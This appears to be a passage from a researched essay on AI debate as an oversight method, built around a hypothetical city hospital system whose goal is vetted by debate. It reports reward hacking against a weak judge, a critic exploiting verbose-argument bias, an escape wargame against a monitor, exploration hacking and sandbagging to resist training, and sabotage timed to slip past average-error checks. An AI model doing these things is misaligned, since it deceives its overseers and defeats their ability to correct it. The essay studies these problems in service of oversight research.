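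Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was a weaker, fixed Gemini model that could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. Without a critic, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic.

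Kenton and colleagues also saw a critic exploit the judge. In early runs with no limit on length, the critic's objections kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured wordy arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain. The researchers suspect that training by debate leads to this kind of exploitation by default. They could detect it because they had the correct answers. A city debating the consequences of a goal would not have those answers, so it would see only that the critic kept winning.

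### When the judge falls far behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap between overseer and AI system widens. Models of different strengths played four games, each between an overseer and a player trying to get past it. The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where someone 400 points behind would normally win about 9% of games. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 points behind in general ability:

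- 51.7% in debate, where the overseer judges which side is right
- 13.5% in Mafia, a party game in which villagers look for a hidden killer
- 10.0% in searching computer code for a deliberately planted flaw
- 9.4% in a wargame about an AI system trying to escape from its developer

Encouragingly, on one set of factual questions, stronger debaters were no better than weaker ones at misleading the judge, while stronger judges did improve. But guessing between two sides is right half the time, so a success rate of 51.7% means the judge's verdict carries very little information. The estimates come from curves fitted to the game results, and they fall further for stronger systems.

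### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten unfamiliar technologies. About half began with a false general belief about the technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

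The experiment doesn't measure the accuracy the theorems rely on, because its judges ruled on whole disputes, while the theorems need an oracle to answer correctly only the small questions at the end of one. The judges' accuracy of 57.6% would be very poor for an oracle. Combining their votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges talk to one another after the debate didn't improve accuracy.

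Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also gave some judges false beliefs and had panels of seven discuss their verdicts. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and an incorrect one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. This fits Voudouris's warning about jurors who make the same errors, although the mixed panels also had more varied personas, which may explain part of the difference.

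Prior beliefs also mattered in Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 6.9% overall, by 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs, and by only 4.7% for sceptics, who most needed correction. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier research that seemed to show that simple oversight methods worked. They found that the human judges had probably benefited from knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

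### Debates without an answer key

No judge in these experiments had to say what would follow if an AI system pursued a stated goal. Most of the experiments use questions with known answers, because judges can't be scored without them. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) illustrates this difficulty with 60 debates between different AI models, which were instructed to weigh competing impacts and show practical consequences. A jury of AI models was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The researchers could not tell which decisions were right, so they did not rely on the jury for their main findings.

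The wargame in Engels and colleagues' study comes closest to an open-ended plan. One model plays an AI system that wants to escape from a fictional company, and another plays its monitor. In each simulated month, both send a list of five actions to a third model, the narrator, which writes what happens next. After five months, the narrator decides whether the system has escaped. The goal is explicit and the players can try almost anything, as the hospital system could. But no judge has to predict the consequences in advance, and the consequences are fictional. In 12% of the games, the AI tries to manipulate the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, so the results may partly reflect the narrator's storytelling habits.

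Researchers could check judges' verdicts against real outcomes by having AI systems debate short-term forecasts. Two systems might argue about whether a new rule for text messages will increase the number of patients who leave one hospital untreated next month. The judge would give a verdict, and a month later researchers could see whether it was right. Several hundred such debates would show how often human judges are right about short-term forecasts involving a single rule. The city would learn less from them about what a more capable system might do over five years with every rule open to change.

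## Open-ended plans: what has to be settled before a guarantee applies

If the hospital system can change any rule, it is hard to say exactly what the debaters are arguing about. Each theorem compares a debate's verdict with the result of a much longer procedure that both sides accepted at the start. In the 2018 theorem the procedure is a game with fixed moves, in doubly-efficient debate it is a list of instructions, and in the recursive protocols it is a way of splitting claims. The city has only a sentence about waiting times, which does not specify such a procedure.

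### The examination that a debate replaces

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues call the longer procedure M. It would produce every possible argument and counterargument at every stage, and a human judge, or a simulation of one, would decide at the end of every path. Nobody could finish M, but a debate follows only one path, and the hope is that well-trained debaters reach the verdict that M would have reached.

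Buhl and colleagues introduce M because nobody can compare a very capable system's answers directly with the truth. They ask whether debate outcomes match M's answers, apart from small errors, and whether M's answers are mostly true. The theorems address only the first question. The claim that M's answers are mostly true is a hypothesis about people and arguments, and it needs separate support for each kind of question.

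For the claim that no hospital refused care last month, M could simply be people reading all 10,000 records. For the stated goal, there are at least two candidates for M. One would go through every plan the system could follow, work out what each would lead to, and ask people whether they accept the result. Before it could start, someone would have to list the system's possible actions, choose how many years to look ahead, and model how patients and staff would respond. The other would use no model and would expand every argument anyone could make about the goal. But every line of argument that depended on a forecast would end in a judge's guess, so the result would be a thorough account of what people expect.

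The AI researcher in Li and colleagues' example also starts from a task whose description is "high-level and somewhat open-ended". By the time of the debate, however, it has produced a study with data and stated assumptions. Social scientists broadly agree on how to check such a study, but no comparable practice exists for checking a goal.

How the question is split can decide the outcome. In the physics debates, Barnes and colleagues noticed that the dishonest debater often broke the problem down wrongly and then made claims that were individually true. An honest debater who could only attack that case tended to do worse than one who also presented a case, so the researchers let both sides present a case and attack the other's.

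Alice could use this tactic in the city by making a separate subclaim for each registered patient that the system will not refuse that patient care. All of these subclaims could be true even if the system turns other people away before they register. Bob would have to object to how she split the claim, which the later rules allow. But the judge would then have to decide whether Alice's cases include everyone the system could affect, which is hardly a smaller question than the original.

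The best reply is to narrow the request until M is well defined. The city could allow the system to change only the staff rota and the advice line's opening hours for four weeks. With 50 possible rotas and ten sets of opening hours, there are 500 combinations a week and 500⁴, or 62.5 billion, possible four-week plans. People could not review them all, but everyone would know what reviewing them meant, and a debate could replace that review if the parties also agreed on how to predict each plan's results. The city would then have a guarantee about a scheduling tool, but it would have given up much of what it wanted from a more capable system.

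### Consequences nobody asked about

Suppose the city asks whether the system would refuse care to anyone who needs it, and Alice correctly persuades the judge that it would not. The system then moves nurses from the wards to the emergency department. Waits fall and nobody goes without emergency care, but patients on the wards get their medicines late. The verdict was correct, but the question did not cover delays in care. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), even when the judge reaches a correct verdict on the question asked, the debaters can still choose which true claims to present.

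Restricting the system to rotas would not have prevented this, because moving a nurse from a ward to the emergency department is a change to a rota.

The city could instead ask whether the goal has *any* consequence that residents would reject. A debater who answers yes can point to medicines arriving late, but a debater who answers no must also defend the claim that the list of harms is complete.

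Buhl and colleagues accept this burden in their own example, an AI agent that does research for an AI company. Their argument includes a separate claim, supported by expert threat modelling, that they have identified all the relevant ways the agent could cause unacceptable harm. The agent could write false research papers, hide malicious code in what it sends out, or escape. The list can be this short because the agent works in an offline datacentre and affects the world only through what leaves the datacentre. A hospital system affects wards, ambulances and pharmacies all day, and no similar barrier limits what could go wrong.

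Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long had to work with lists that might be incomplete. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety researchers for borrowing the term "safety case" from these industries but leaving out much of the method. In their view, the AI versions tend to argue that a system is safe to release because its developers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft are safe because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, and testing was only one step. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards first, then set an acceptable level of risk and keep monitoring the system until they retire it.

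For the city, this would mean treating every verdict as provisional. When a ward reports the first late dose, someone adds late medicines to the list and the debaters argue about the goal again. This is better than claiming that the list is already complete. It works well for harms that people notice early and that do limited damage, but poorly when the first sign of a harm is a disaster.

### Words that change meaning between subclaims

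A judge who sees only a small piece of an argument does not see how the rest of it uses the same words. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a debater who claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. The debater can say that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Both subclaims are true if "between" includes the endpoints, but then 5 counts twice. If 5 counts only once, one of the subclaims is false.

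The hospital system's goal contains a word that can do the same work. Alice might argue that patients will get treatment within half an hour, on these grounds:

1. Under the new system, a typical wait will end within half an hour.
2. When a patient's wait ends, treatment begins.

The first claim is true if a wait ends when a nurse writes down the patient's name, and the second is true if it ends when a doctor starts work. Neither definition makes both claims true, but a judge who sees only one claim may have no reason to object.

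Better debaters alone would not remove this problem, because M, the full examination, has it too. Buhl and colleagues point out that if human judges see only the final pieces, M might accept an argument whose terms change meaning from one piece to another. A debate could then agree with M and still give a false answer. Cross-examination guards against this by comparing the answers of separate copies of a debater, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

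The obvious remedy is to fix definitions in advance. In Barnes and Christiano's experiments with human debaters, the players could ask a "question-definer", who did not see the debate, to explain what the problem meant. The city could appoint a clerk to do this and hold every later debate to the clerk's answers.

The clerk can settle what the city means by "wait", but the system will act on its own meaning. Since the system is honest, the city can ask several copies of it whether a patient who goes home unseen is still waiting. If they all say yes, that loophole is closed for now. If they disagree, that doesn't mean any of them is lying, because the system may never have had to settle the case. The stated goal would then be true but incomplete, and no debate about its consequences could be more definite than the goal. The city could ask the system to adopt a longer goal that includes the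 clerk's definitions. The city would have to repeat the questions after each upgrade and for each new kind of case.

### What a debater knows but cannot argue

Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or computation, and the other is to learn from data and generalise. Debate tests the first kind of knowledge, because an opponent can dispute a step.

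Barnes and colleagues ran into the second kind when they tried a physics question about slinkies, which are toy springs. Videos showed clearly what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. The team decided to avoid such questions, and wrote that they neither expected nor required debate to work when a debater could say only that the evidence favored one answer.

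Much of what anyone knows about the effects of a target may be like this. For example, Bob's suspicion that patients go missing when waits fall quickly might come from the records of 40 hospitals. Lechner and colleagues think AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computing power than in having learned facts about the world that people have not. If they are right, a capable debater's best evidence about a goal will often be of this kind. Buhl and colleagues raise the same worry about research plans, which experts often judge by taste.

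Alice and Bob may fail to warn the city because they don't foresee a consequence, as with the unanswered text message, or because they foresee it but have no argument for it that a judge can check.

Barnes and Christiano see two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws. Otherwise, people would have to trust what a model has learned from its data, without verifying each conclusion by debate. One approach to earning that trust is learning the prior. A model searches for a written set of background beliefs that people find plausible and that would have led them to predict the known data well. People, or models that imitate them, then apply those beliefs to questions without data.

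For the hospitals, one such belief might be that when waits fall by a third within a year, some patients have usually stopped coming. Residents could read it, ask whether it makes sense, and compare it with the records of the 40 hospitals. This is better than an unexplained suspicion. However, people ran those hospitals, and their staff sometimes ignored bad instructions or complained about them. A belief that fits the records may be of little use in predicting the effects of a system that rewrites every procedure at once. A core issue, according to Christiano, is how models generalise from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't. In *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021), he called relying on incentives for very long-term predictions "basically a dead end".

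Two measures would help. The city could keep the old records, so that a debater could point to the 36 out of 40 hospitals where patients went missing, and Bob or the judge could count them. The dispute would then narrow to whether this city resembles those 36 hospitals. The city could also approve goals for short periods, because a forecast about next month can be checked next month. Neither measure helps with a consequence that takes years to appear and has no precedent.

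### The four claims of the safety case

Even if the city has a procedure, a list, agreed definitions, and debaters who know what matters, some verdicts will still be wrong. Buhl and colleagues describe a setting in which a low error rate would be tolerable, rather than trying to eliminate errors.

Their research agent works on questions about AI development that would take a person 5 to 15 days. It runs for perhaps 12 hours in its offline datacentre and returns something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The developers use debate to assess every action as well as every answer, including whether an action is the right next step, and regularly retrain the models on the results. A separate version of the model checks the finished paper through repeated debates, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

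The case that this is safe rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to the best play available to them, so that neither could gain much by changing its policy.
2. Debaters who play this well are wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with an error rate of ε.

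The evidence on the first claim is mixed. Debate training achieved little with Guan and Hou's small models, but it made the model that Kenton and colleagues trained better at mathematics.

A debater might also engage in *exploration hacking*, which means deliberately avoiding some of its options to influence the outcome of training. Reinforcement learning strengthens moves that a model tries and is rewarded for, so it cannot strengthen a move the model never makes. If Bob never raised a certain kind of objection to the hospital goal, Alice would never learn to answer it, and the rewards could level off as though both had reached their best play.

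Buhl and colleagues therefore require *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards from strategies they have not tried. One idea is to train another model to predict how much more reward further exploration would gain. Another is to hold Alice's policy fixed and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is evidence that Alice was not holding back. These tests measure only the reward a model is forgoing, so nobody has to define or detect a hidden motive. They are much less useful if the judge rewards the wrong answers.

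In 2025 nobody knew how to obtain such a guarantee, which the sketch describes as a major gap. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that models fine-tuned to hold back can resist training, although monitoring detected the simple forms of resistance tested. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found, using small models and quiz questions, that weaker judges and longer debates slowed improvement in models set up to underperform.

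The second claim depends on M and on how often the human judges err. Buhl and colleagues limit the agent to factual and conceptual questions about AI research, partly because they expect people to have fewer systematic biases on those questions, and they exclude questions that involve value judgements. This would rule out the hospital debate, because deciding what counts as refusing care is a value judgement. The city could make its value judgements first, by publishing rulings on a few hundred example cases, and leave only factual disputes to the debaters. But a new method of shortening waits would still produce cases that the rulings did not cover.

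The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it would take to do serious damage. Suppose the research agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, one in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotaging a paper takes ten bad actions. If the bad actions fall at random, about one run in nine million will contain ten or more. But a system whose goal was to cause harm could take no bad actions in nine runs out of ten and ten in the other. It would sabotage a tenth of the papers with the same average error rate.

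An average error rate therefore gives little protection against errors the system can choose. Buhl and colleagues allow for this by assuming the worst about every error the judges miss. They rely on the resets to stop one run from building on another, and on the repeated final check to make sabotage difficult within a single run. They conclude that current techniques do not yet make the whole argument strong. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no documented case of a leading AI developer using such oversight protocols in production.

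### One approval and every later action

If only the goal is debated, a single mistake is enough to approve a bad one. Suppose debates are wrong 1% of the time and the hospital system makes 1,000 decisions a day for five years, or 1,825,000 in all. If the city debates every decision, it will approve about ten bad ones a day, or 18,250 over the five years. If it debates only the goal, and a bad goal spoils every decision, it has a 1% chance of 1,825,000 bad decisions, which also averages 18,250.

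The two policies differ in what the city can do about its mistakes. When errors arrive ten at a time, staff can find some of them on the first day and retrain the system that night. When they all come from one approval, 99 cities in 100 see no errors, and in the remaining city every decision is wrong. There are no later verdicts on the goal to learn from. A real bad goal would probably spoil only some decisions, such as those about patients who don't answer text messages, which would make it harder to notice.

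The idea of a low-stakes setting comes from Christiano, who defines it as one in which people care very little about any small number of decisions. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take account of the first, and *T* the total number. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as people would want, to the order of

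ρ*k*√*T*.

The loss per decision then shrinks as *T* grows, so a system in use for long enough does nearly as well as a perfect one. How soon this happens depends on *k*. Suppose each of the 1,825,000 hospital decisions puts one unit of value at stake and the formula's unstated constant is one. With daily retraining, *k* is 1,000 and the formula allows a loss of about 1.35 million units, or 74% of everything at stake. Hourly retraining reduces this to about 3%.

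Approving a goal doesn't fit this formula for any choice of *k*. Christiano measures the harm from a decision by assuming that the system acts well at every later step. That is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of sending one patient to an advice line. But approving a goal determines what the system tries to do at the later steps, so assuming that those steps go well removes the harm of a wrong approval from the calculation. If the calculation includes harm from the later steps, ρ is as large as everything at stake.

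The city's best option is to limit each approval. For example, it could let the system pursue the goal in one hospital for a month, check what happened, and debate the goal again before renewing the approval. A wrong approval would then cover about 30,000 decisions if that hospital made all 1,000 of the daily decisions, or about 3,000 if it made a tenth of them. Review works only if the harm becomes visible within the month and the city can still turn the system off, and it doesn't help patients who have already been harmed.

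Frequent small approvals have a weakness too. Christiano warns that even where nothing big can change quickly, a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. Suppose the system gives patients 24 hours to answer a text message before it closes their records, and each week it asks to shorten the period by a tenth. Every week a judge might reasonably find that such a small change denies nobody care. After 30 weeks, patients have about an hour. The debates would have to cover how each proposal differs from the original rules as well as from last week's, and someone would have to decide in advance which cumulative changes to track.

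For actions too dangerous to try even once, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating candidate actions before the system takes any of them. They also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about severe harms, so the remaining errors would be minor. That seems right for a locked hospital door, which any judge would notice, but the closed record of a stroke patient looks like routine administration. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a protocol with formal guarantees for AI agents that take many actions in sequence. It combines methods for making agents act cautiously with conformal techniques, which use past cases to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. A system rewriting the rules of a city's hospitals will keep producing situations unlike those past cases, so the city would have to keep recalibrating the threshold.
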